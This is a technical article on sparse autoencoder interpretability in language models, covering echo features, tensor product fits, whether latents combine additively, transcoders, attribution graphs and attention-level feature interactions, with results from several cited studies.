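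Suppose we train a probe to detect toxic content from the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless word such as "the". The first number in that token's activation is always 0, so the probe learns the direction (0, 1). A probe trained on every token might learn (1, 1) instead. Both probes can predict well, and they differ only because we trained them on different tokens.

Suppose that later layers set the next word's toxicity to 0.9 times the first number plus 0.1 times the second. At a toxic word that follows a harmless one, the vector is (1, 0), so the next word's toxicity is 0.9. Subtracting the last-token probe's direction gives (1, −1), which lowers the toxicity only to 0.8. Subtracting v lowers it to 0. In general, the best edit subtracts some amount of each direction, and the amounts depend on how later layers use the directions. A dictionary with several toxicity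 latents would not provide these amounts, so an engineer would have to find them by experiment.

The example shows only that echoes could cause the discrepancy. Simpler explanations could also account for the linear probe's poor steering in AxBench. The probe may rely on a correlated property that the model doesn't use, or the directions for reading and writing a feature may differ because features overlap. If echoes are responsible, adding the missing echo to the steering direction should close much of the gap.

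Echoes also complicate the opposite experiment, removing a direction to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Removing v leaves Av in place, so the behaviour may continue even if the model normally uses v to produce it.

### 159 latents for 29,645 sentences

Zhang and McCoy examined dictionaries learned from data with a known relational structure. Every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef". The subject and object came from a list of 77 occupations, and the verb was "see", "help", "visit", "teach" or "call". All combinations make 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences.

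One study fitted a tensor product representation to sentence vectors from three language models and three embedding models, with words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. The language model vectors came from the final layer at the full stop, while the embedding models produce one vector for the whole sentence. The fit explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors and 64–74% in the language models' vectors.

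They then calculated a sparse autoencoder directly from each fit, with one latent for each word in each role. There are 77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs, so it has 159 latents. The latent for "actor as subject" needs three steps:

1. Undo the fit's final linear map to get an estimate of the table of fillers and roles.
2. Multiply the table by the unbinding vector for "subject", which gives an estimate of the subject's filler vector.
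3. Take the inner product of this estimate with the filler vector for "actor".

All three steps are linear, so a single encoder row can do them all. The decoder is the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder.

Zhang and McCoy compared these autoencoders with two kinds they trained. One was an ordinary TopK autoencoder with 1,024 to 4,096 latents. The other had 159 latents and an extra loss that trained each one to respond to an assigned word in an assigned role. The table gives R², the share of variance the reconstruction explains, followed by a quality score. Quality is the chance that a latent is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on one without it, averaged over latents. A TopK latent's concept is the word and role it matched best on the training sentences. Random guessing would give a quality score of 50%.

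| Model | TopK | Trained with labels | Calculated from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980, 72.5% | 0.968, 100.0% | 0.929, 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989, 92.6% | 0.987, 97.3% | 0.968, 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.8% | 0.965, 99.4% | 0.916, 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.1% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.993, 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 94.0% | 0.989, 99.9% | 0.982, 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.9% | 0.991, 99.5% | 0.985, 99.9% |

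The calculated autoencoders come close to the trained ones, and Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor product structure can explain why sparse autoencoders work on these vectors. The R² values are weaker evidence for this than they look. In OLMo-2-13B, the calculated autoencoder explains 98% of the variance, although the fit it was calculated from explains only 64%. This is probably because the fit treats each word as present or absent, while a latent's activation can vary from sentence to sentence. The high R² may therefore mean only that 159 readings are enough to capture most of the variation among sentences in which just three words change.

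The quality score barely tests whether a latent distinguishes roles. A latent that fires equally on "actor" as subject and as object would still score about 99.4% as a latent for "actor as subject". It would tie on sentences with another subject and "actor" as the object, but these make up only 1 in 77 of the sentences without an actor as subject, and it would win on the rest. That score is higher than the average for any of the TopK autoencoders, so their scores don't show that training produced separate subject and object latents. A stricter test would compare "the actor will see the chef" with "the chef will see the actor".

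The vectors themselves do separate the roles. In EmbeddingGemma, linear probes identified the subject and the object more than 99.8% of the time. If the vectors contained both nouns but not their roles, the probes would have had to guess which was which, and they would have been right about half the time.

### What the list leaves out

The 159 latents are an efficient description because each sentence needs only three of them, and the number of latents grows with the number of words, not sentences. The m² problem doesn't arise because the network binds each noun to one of two roles instead of binding nouns directly to one another. A dictionary with a latent for every subject-object pair would need 77 × 77 = 5,929 latents for the nouns alone.

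But nothing in the list connects "actor as subject" with "actor as object" except their labels. Before the final linear map, the inner product of two such directions is

⟨f₁r₁ᵀ, f₂r₂ᵀ⟩ = ⟨f₁, f₂⟩ × ⟨r₁, r₂⟩

If the two role vectors are perpendicular, the result is zero no matter which words fill the roles, so "actor as subject" is no more similar to "actor as object" than to "chef as object".

Comparing when the latents fire also doesn't show which subject latent and which object latent stand for the same word. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" fire together in five sentences, one for each verb, and so do "actor as subject" and "chef as object". The comparison does show which latents share a role, because two subject latents never fire together.

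People can match two latents by reading their labels when each latent stands for a single noun. This gets harder when the labels are vague, or when two latents for the same concept have different labels because they activate in different kinds of text.

The tensor product fit uses the same filler vector for "actor" as subject and as object, which supplies the missing connection between the two. Zhang and McCoy tested whether this connection is real by leaving seven nouns out of the subject position during fitting and seven others out of the object position. For the embedding models, the fit explained 95% of the variance in sentences with these unseen combinations, compared with 97% in other new sentences. It could correctly predict "professor as subject" because the fitting data included "professor" as an object. A dictionary that learns each direction separately cannot make that prediction.

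Zhang and McCoy also used the fit to edit language models during a run. The prompt contained a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student" and then the start of the passive version, which the model had to complete with "linguist". They used the fit to calculate the effect of changing the subject, without running the model on a second prompt. Across layers and token positions, the results correlated at over 0.999 with those of ordinary activation patching.

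These results all depend on one sentence template, in which the subject is always the first noun and the object always the second, so a latent labelled "subject" may instead represent "first noun". McCoy and colleagues' earlier finding that full-stop vectors mainly store word order makes this more likely. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles themselves and trained their autoencoders only on these sentences. If a dictionary were trained on ordinary text, each word would appear in many more roles, most of them rarely.

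### Looking for echoes in real models

Wattenberg and Viégas saw possible signs of relational structure in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer transformer. The dictionary had separate latents for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions. Multiplication would produce such latents, but so would ordinary feature splitting. Anders and colleagues found that dictionaries can learn combinations even when a network only adds its features, so these latents are weak evidence of binding.

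Induction latents are a clearer case of a concept in a different role. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, a language model can predict "Potter" by copying what followed the first time. Kissane and colleagues trained dictionaries on attention outputs and found many latents that each represent a particular token the model is about to predict in this way. A latent for "Potter comes next" could be an echo of a latent for "this token is Potter". The two would also affect the output differently, as in the toxicity example. But finding both doesn't show that one matrix connects all such pairs.

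The same question applies to name latents. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary by hand for sentences in which one person gives something to another. They described activations in GPT-2 Small as an average plus one vector for the giver's name, one for the receiver's name and one for which name comes first. "John" therefore has two vectors, one for each role. They tried other ways to divide up the sentences, and none worked better. Some of the sparse autoencoders they trained on the same task allowed edits almost as good as those made with the hand-built dictionary. This fits the idea of echo features, but the researchers had put the roles into their dictionary themselves.

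The closest to a direct test of the Av prediction is a study of small transformers that solve mazes. The input lists which neighbouring cells are connected, and attention heads gather this information. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) compares the directions a sparse autoencoder finds for these connections with those obtained by multiplying a cell's token vector by the matrix that an attention head applies to what it copies. The result of that multiplication corresponds to Av. The two sets of directions agreed and showed the same division of the maze among the heads. Changing what the heads copied also changed the matching latents. A dictionary can therefore learn the directions that a head's matrix creates. The comparison confirms only half of the prediction, because it doesn't show whether the original directions, v, have latents of their own.

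Anthropic researchers had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. From these labelled examples, rather than from a sparse autoencoder, they computed two sets of directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for the current speaker and one for the other speaker. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, yet the similarities among emotions followed much the same pattern in both, as they would if one set were a rotated copy of the other. The match may not be exact, because the directions for the other speaker also seemed to reflect how the current speaker might react.

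Whether echoes appear as separate latents also depends on the autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested several designs on sentences from an artificial language and found that SpaDE was good at distinguishing the same part of speech at different positions in a sentence, while the others represented it more uniformly. A network may therefore still have echo features even if the dictionary has no latents for them.

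Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a stronger test, which is to look for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their duplicates. Researchers would have to fit the matrix on some pairs and check whether it predicts the partners of latents they left out, because a matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers can map any 4,096 linearly independent directions onto any others. If the matrix passed, they would still need to edit the model to find out whether the model uses the connection. Activations can have a compositional structure that the model does not use, as the discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed* points out.

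## Do latents combine by simple addition?

Latents could combine by addition in two senses. The first concerns how the model builds an activation vector from text. If "yellow" activates some latents and "shovel" activates others, "yellow shovel" would activate both groups. The second concerns what later layers do with that vector. If one latent raises the score of a word by 2 and another raises it by 1, the two together would raise it by 3. In experiments from 2026, an adjective switched off many of the noun's latents, but the effects of the latents active at one token came close to adding up.

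### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues call a dictionary union-consistent if two features together activate all the latents that either activates alone, and no others. Suppose one feature alone activates latents 3 and 8, and another activates 5 and 9. If the pair activates 3, 5, 8 and 12, latent 9 is missing and latent 12 is unexpected. They first tested this on artificial vectors built from up to 100 nearly perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. They used two scales, one where 1 means no missing latents and one where 1 means no unexpected latents. ReLU dictionaries mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, and the errors were mainly missing latents in narrow dictionaries. In a larger test with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, some dictionaries did well despite having fewer latents than features.

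These vectors were sums by construction, so the test shows only that a dictionary can preserve a sum when the network produces one. A high score also doesn't prove that the latents match the features. Bolik and colleagues warn that a very narrow dictionary can score well because many inputs activate the same few latents.

For real models, they wrote 200 chains of phrases that start from a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", and add up to five adjectives one at a time. They looked only at the noun's own tokens and measured the lost-latent rate:

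lost-latent rate = latents active for the bare noun but not for the longer phrase / latents active for the bare noun

If "shovel" activates 40 latents and 12 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%. A union-consistent dictionary would have a rate of zero.

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, the rate was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep layers. Adding four more adjectives raised it by about 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

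The GPT-2 result isn't evidence against addition, because those dictionaries use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token. Any latent that "yellow" switches on must replace another, so a TopK dictionary cannot pass this test. The Gemma dictionaries are trained only to reach a certain average number of active latents, so they could use more on a longer phrase, but many latents still switched off.

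### When should a latent disappear?

Some latents may be correct to switch off when words are combined. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) found that people judge small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" therefore changes the size people expect as well as the material. If a model represents spoons in the same way, a latent for smallness should be active at "spoon" and may correctly be inactive at "wooden spoon".

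Other adjectives cancel part of the noun's meaning. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an alleged thief, who may not be a thief. The meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket" doesn't come from the literal meanings of its words, and *PolySAE* (2026) uses this example to argue for a decoder with interaction terms. But Bolik and colleagues mostly used adjectives for colour, size and condition, such as "yellow" in "yellow shovel", which leave the noun's meaning intact.

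The wording of the test may also matter. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows "a", while in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective and comes one word later. Dictionaries contain latents that respond to a token only in a particular context, and some of these would switch off regardless of the adjective's meaning. This could help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. Changes in wording affect latents in consistent ways. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for latents whose activation moves in the same direction across most variants of a prompt. In 27 dictionaries for eight language models, the changes it identified also appeared in variants not used to find them.

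### Why the latents switch off

Bolik and colleagues examined each lost latent's reading, the weighted sum the encoder uses to determine whether the latent is active. A clearly negative reading means the activation vector now points away from the latent's encoder direction, while a reading near zero means the vector has almost no component along that direction.

They also applied each layer's dictionary to earlier layers to check whether lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier. Around 80% of these now had readings near zero at the noun, and few were clearly negative. So in most cases, the adjective seems to have weakened the signal without reversing it.

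For the Gemma dictionaries, which use JumpReLU, "near zero" covers every reading whose size is at or below the latent's threshold. A latent therefore counts as lost even if its reading only fell from just above the threshold to just below it, so the lost-latent rate exaggerates these small changes. A measure based on activation strengths would show how often this happens.

Two models did not fit the pattern, perhaps because their dictionaries use different rules for when a latent is active. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of these latents had clearly negative readings. Its dictionaries use plain ReLU, where an inactive latent never has a positive reading, so only readings between −0.1 and 0 could count as near zero. In GPT-2, few of the lost latents fell into either category. Its dictionaries use TopK, where a latent can have a strongly positive reading and still be inactive because other latents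 have higher ones.

Interference could cause some of the losses, since decoder directions overlap. To estimate its effect, Bolik and colleagues added large numbers of random latent directions to the noun's activation vector. In the Gemma models, directions with positive weights could switch off a share of latents similar to that lost with real adjectives, but mainly in the early and middle layers. The losses from real adjectives grew with depth, so interference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

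They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are meant to reduce it, had similar losses to other designs. That comparison is weak because all the Matryoshka dictionaries were for Gemma models and all the others were for different models, and because nesting only partly prevents absorption. Another possible cause is that the dictionary's training text contained few yellow shovels, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that their dictionaries did badly on new combinations of features.

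### Removing latents in combination

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of latents add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They removed different combinations of these latents and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error. After each removal, they recorded one number from the output, such as how much higher the model scored the correct form of a verb than the wrong one.

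There are 65,536 possible combinations of 16 latents, of which they tried 384 per prompt. They used 256 to fit an additive model, which predicts the output as

c + the sum of wᵢ over the latents that remain

where c is a constant and wᵢ is the estimated effect of latent i. They used the other 128 to calculate the additivity residual, which is the mean squared error of the predictions divided by the variance of the outputs. A residual of 0.05 means that adding separate effects explains 95% of the variance.

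The residual can be small even when two latents interact substantially. Suppose the output is 0 without either latent, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both, where simple addition would give 2. The best additive model predicts −0.25 for neither, 1.25 for one and 2.75 for both, so it is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases. Dividing the mean squared error of 0.0625 by the variance of 1.1875 gives a residual of only 0.053.

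Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 settings, so separate effects explained most of the variance in every setting. But the experiment covered only 16 latents, and many dictionaries have far more latents active at once. On a number-comparison task in Gemma 3 1B, going from 6 to 20 latents raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087.

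### Learned latents against rotated ones

If every layer after the edit computed only weighted sums, any way of dividing up the activation vector would give a residual of zero. To find out whether the learned latents are a particularly good way, Ma and colleagues compared them with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures had the same total and covered the same subspace. With three contributions δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, for example, one set of mixtures is

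(−δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃)/3, (2δ₁ − δ₂ + 2δ₃)/3 and (2δ₁ + 2δ₂ − δ₃)/3

These mixtures also add up to δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃. The change from the original contributions to the mixtures is a kind of rotation.

The learned latents had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, but the gap varied a lot. The table shows some of the largest and smallest gaps. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the learned latents had a lower residual than the median rotation.

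| Model and behaviour | Learned latents | Rotated mixtures | Prompts where learned latents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B, copying a name | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B, choosing who receives something | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

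The learned latents could have an advantage even if their effects are not independent. A learned latent is either present at its usual strength or absent, and a straight line can fit any response measured at only two strengths. If one latent causes most of the change in the output, the residual will be low however curved the model's response to that latent is. Removing mixtures sets the same latent to many strengths. In the example with three contributions, δ₁ can range from −1/3 to 4/3 of its normal strength, so the curvature appears as an interaction. A low residual would then mean that the dictionary had isolated a direction that matters for the behaviour, which is useful, but not that several latents act separately.

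Residuals were also lower in later layers in eight of nine comparisons. In Mistral 7B, the residual for copying a name fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The rotated mixtures usually improved with depth too, so the drop is probably partly because less computation remains after a late layer. Smaller edits were also more additive. The residual fell in eight of nine settings when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution.

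### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues then added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents. They measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of combinations not used for fitting. Its average over the 18 settings rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, and it improved in every setting. Replacing the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three latents worked less well, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more terms.

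Additive predictions were much worse for steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer's dictionary, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions under 1,024 combinations of these directions. The additive model had a residual of 0.64 and a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Adding pair terms lowered the residual to 0.39 and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. However, when they fitted each of the 14 subjects separately, pair terms made the ranking worse in four, including law and mathematics.

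One likely reason for the difference is that adding a direction at layer 12 changes the activations that all the later directions are added to. Accuracy also changes less smoothly than a score, because the model's answer changes only when another option's score overtakes that of the current answer.

Steering experiments that did not use latents have had mixed results. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two steering vectors at once reduced expression of the intended traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking works reliably if each is added at the right layer and strength. The vectors combined better when they were closer to perpendicular. Some of the disagreement may arise because getting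 both attributes into a reply is an easier standard to meet than predicting the exact size of their joint effect.

### How both results can hold

Bolik and colleagues changed the text, so the model computed a new activation vector, and all the layers before the noun's vector could combine "yellow" with "shovel" nonlinearly. Ma and colleagues kept the text fixed and removed parts of a vector that the model had already computed. The decoder forms its reconstruction by adding such parts together, so only the layers after the edit could produce an interaction.

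Suppose "shovel" activates latents for tools, digging and metal, while "yellow shovel" activates latents for tools, digging and beach toys. The phrase doesn't activate the metal latent, so its latents are not the union of those for "yellow" and "shovel". The three latents active in "yellow shovel" can still have additive effects on the model's prediction of the next word. If they do, we could predict the effect of removing two of them by adding the effects of removing each one, but we could not have predicted which latents would be active from "yellow" and "shovel" alone.

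Ma and colleagues also fitted a separate additive model to each prompt, so a latent's effect can differ from one prompt to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effects of steering varied with the input and were sometimes the opposite of those intended.

### Additive effects without binding

Additive effects can occur whether or not a network represents relations. In the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, a duck on a capybara is represented as the sum of two echo features, "duck on top" and "capybara underneath". If each adds 1 to the model's score for "the duck is on top", their effects are perfectly additive even though the relation is represented. A plain sum of "duck" and "capybara" loses the relation, but its effects could be perfectly additive too.

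An interaction doesn't prove binding either. Suppose each of two latents can by itself raise the score of the word "sad" to its maximum. The score is 0 with neither latent and 1 with one or both. This is a strong interaction, but the latents could represent unrelated reasons for sadness.

Some forms of binding would look additive in this kind of experiment. When a model matches Bob to Thailand by comparing an identifier s on one token with an identifier t on another, the result depends on the product s × t. Ma and colleagues edited only one token at a time. If t stays fixed, the product is a constant times s, so the effects of latents that contribute to s add up.

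In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues gave an image model pictures of 18 coloured shapes and trained probes on the single vector that summarises each picture. Linear probes could tell fairly well which colours and shapes were present, but they recovered only 0.8% of the remaining information about which colour went with which shape. Probes that could multiply pairs of numbers in the vector recovered 37.9%. A probe that could select among the vectors for different parts of the picture recovered 94.1%, so most of the binding information was spread over several vectors.

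Adding latents can also produce a phrase with a relation in it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds a latent's direction to a language model's activations and has the model describe it. When the directions for two latents were added together, one for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee, the model's description was "love of coffee". The sum includes no latent for "of", so the model probably supplied the most plausible relation between the two concepts. Choosing the most plausible relation would give the wrong result for "dog", "man" and "bite" if the man had bitten the dog.

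## Can dictionaries be built to show relations?

"Relation" can mean several things. In a hierarchy, one concept is a kind of another, as a comma is a kind of punctuation mark. In a computation, one latent helps activate another in a later layer. In binding, two items belong together in a particular text, such as Alice and France in "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand." A method that shows one of these relations may miss the others. For example, a complete hierarchy of concepts would not include where Alice lives.

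### Parents and children

Researchers have usually looked for hierarchies by checking when latents fire. If a punctuation latent fires on 990 of the 1,000 tokens where a comma latent fires, its coverage is 0.99 and it counts as the comma latent's parent. Cao and colleagues found that this rule pairs unrelated latents. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of their test tokens, so it counted as the parent of most narrower latents. Another fired on words for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on political words, which made it the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat".

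They added a second condition, based on directions. They trained a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires, then took the inner product of the probe's direction with each latent's decoder direction. The pair's score was the lower of the two results. The time latent had a low inner product with the probe for the political words, so that pair failed.

Tree SAE assigns most latents a parent from an earlier group and lets a latent fire only when its parent does. Its loss uses nested reconstructions, as Matryoshka training does. If a child latent has not fired for 10 million tokens, training can move it to another parent, favouring parents that fire often or leave large errors.

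Tree SAE needs no labels, and Cao and colleagues report that it learns substantially more coherent pairs than earlier designs. But the design guarantees coverage, and the loss encourages parent and child directions to align, so the result mostly confirms that training worked as intended. The probe also learns from the child latent's activations, so it can't show whether that latent is an artefact. Edits to the language model would be better evidence. If the model uses the hierarchy, removing the punctuation direction should affect how it handles both commas and question marks, while removing the comma direction should not affect how it handles question marks.

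### From one latent to the next

A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from latents in Pythia-70M. They trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, and treated each latent and each reconstruction error as a node in a graph.

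They then compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how much the model preferred "are" to "is". A node's effect is the change in this preference when the node's value is replaced with its value from the other prompt. Testing every node separately would be slow, so they estimated each effect by multiplying the difference in the node's value by the slope of the preference. If a latent's activation is 0 for "teacher" and 2 for "teachers", and the preference rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 1. They estimated the effects of connections between nodes similarly and discarded the weak ones.

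Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But they used "neuron" for any single coordinate, including those of the residual stream, which are no more special than other directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that actual MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder latents. The count of 100 nodes also understates the circuit's size, because a single error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance.

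These connections describe only the prompts the researchers tested. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, because an MLP lies between the two and its effect changes with the input.

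A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. For two transcoder latents at the same token, leaving aside rescaling between layers, the earlier one contributes

z × ⟨d, w⟩

to the later one's reading. Here z and d are the earlier latent's activation and decoder direction, and w is the later latent's encoder row. Only z depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the strength of the connection from the weights alone. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents.

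### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To make a graph for one prompt, they follow these steps:

1. Run the model and record its attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. Freeze these patterns, along with the factors that rescale the vectors.
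2. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions. Add what the reconstructions miss as error nodes, so that the final output is exactly the model's own.
3. Calculate each connection. If a latent has activation 2, a head attends to its token with weight 0.5, and the path to a later latent has strength 0.3, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.
4. Remove nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

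For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position. Those latents feed into others that promote "DAG".

Training a transcoder needs no labels, but its graph describes a replacement model that may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same edits to both models. The resulting changes were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over more layers.

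Cross-layer latents can hide intermediate steps. On one prompt, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents repeatedly reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer version did not show this interaction. Transcoder latents may also be less distinct from neurons than they seem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many are "neurons in disguise".

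Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behaviour, because they have no inputs in the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced why the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but because attention is frozen, it doesn't show why the model attended to that token instead of another. Binding may depend on this choice, since a model that matches identifiers has to find the right token before it can copy from it.

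### Why one token attends to another

To decide where to attend, an attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it could attend to. The inner product of the query and a key is the score for that token, and tokens with higher scores get more attention. In the simplest design, the score is

xᵀWy

where x and y are the residual stream vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced both vectors with their sparse autoencoder decompositions. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of latents,

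zᵢ z′ⱼ ⟨dᵢ, Wdⱼ⟩

plus terms for the baselines and errors. With 50 active latents at each token, there are 2,500 pairs for every head.

In the Aunt Sally example, latents for an aunt's or uncle's name made the earlier "Sally" attract attention. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the effect of these latents on the keys of only 3% to 10% of the attention heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead.

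They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the latents for the two matched, while others responded to mismatches such as "red" and "banana". Replacing the yellow latent with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

Of the methods that need no labels, this comes closest to showing binding, because each term connects a latent at one token with a latent at another. But the model learned during training, rather than from the text, that bananas are yellow. To show that Alice lives in France according to a particular text, the pairs would have to include latents for matching identifiers, and Kamath and colleagues leave entity binding to future work. The scores also don't fully explain attention, because a token can gain attention when another token's score falls.

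Other groups have made similar breakdowns. Liu and Deng use the weights to estimate which latents would attend to which others. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) lists query and key latents for a model further trained to have sparse attention. Neuronpedia has graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include sparse attention units as well as transcoders.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) suggests training dictionaries directly on the queries and keys. A study of grammatical number has tried this.

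### Tracing a plural from noun to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with a distant subject. They paired sentence openings such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...", and measured the model's preference for singular or plural forms across 367 verbs. They then copied a latent's value from one opening into the other and measured how much later latents, or the verb preference, changed. The dictionaries needed no labels, but the researchers supplied the sentence pairs and the list of verbs.

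One latent in the first MLP marks plural nouns, and another, in the last attention layer, promotes plural verbs. Setting the noun latent in a plural sentence to the value it has for a singular subject moved the verb latent, on average, 75% of the way to its own level for a singular subject. Some of the information travelled directly from the subject to the last token. The rest went through the token just after the subject, such as "that", a path similar to one Marks and colleagues had found in the same model.

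The longer path also helps explain an error. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". But the model copies a plural latent from "lawyers" onto every later token in the clause, including "minister", where it favours a plural verb. Removing this latent from the last token in such sentences made the model favour a singular verb more strongly. The latent therefore seems to record that the main subject is plural without linking that subject to its own verb.

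An edit can change the verb's number even when the model doesn't normally use the edited latent for agreement with the main subject. When the researchers switched on another latent at the end of these sentences, it strongly promoted plural verbs. In unedited sentences, however, it followed the number of the noun inside the clause.

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a latent, shared by the query and key, that marks a noun as the subject. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on the queries and keys of each head, then removed these latents one at a time from the query of an important head. Removal weakened the link between the noun and verb latents by more than half for 11.04% of the latents, compared with 11.62% of random directions. The query and key dictionaries had reconstructed their vectors exceptionally well, so good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether the latents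 capture relations.

The failure applies to one head in one small model. Kamath and colleagues' approach, which starts from residual stream latents, may still work here. Solinsky and Pakhomov's checks on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B covered only the vectors the models look up for each token. Nearly all the latents that affected agreement in these checks marked the plural. Singular may therefore be the default in all three models, but the checks didn't trace the path to the verb.

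### Finding a match with contrast pairs

A more supervised method can isolate a match between a query and a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares keys that match a query in one chosen property with keys that don't.

Suppose the query contains s times a direction u, and the key contains t times a direction v, where s and t are each 1 or −1. The tensor product of each query and key is a table, and we average these tables separately for matching and mismatched pairs. In matching pairs, s × t is always 1, so the u and v terms contribute uvᵀ to the average. In mismatched pairs, s × t is always −1, so they contribute −uvᵀ. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels whatever is the same in both and leaves 2uvᵀ, from which we can recover both directions.

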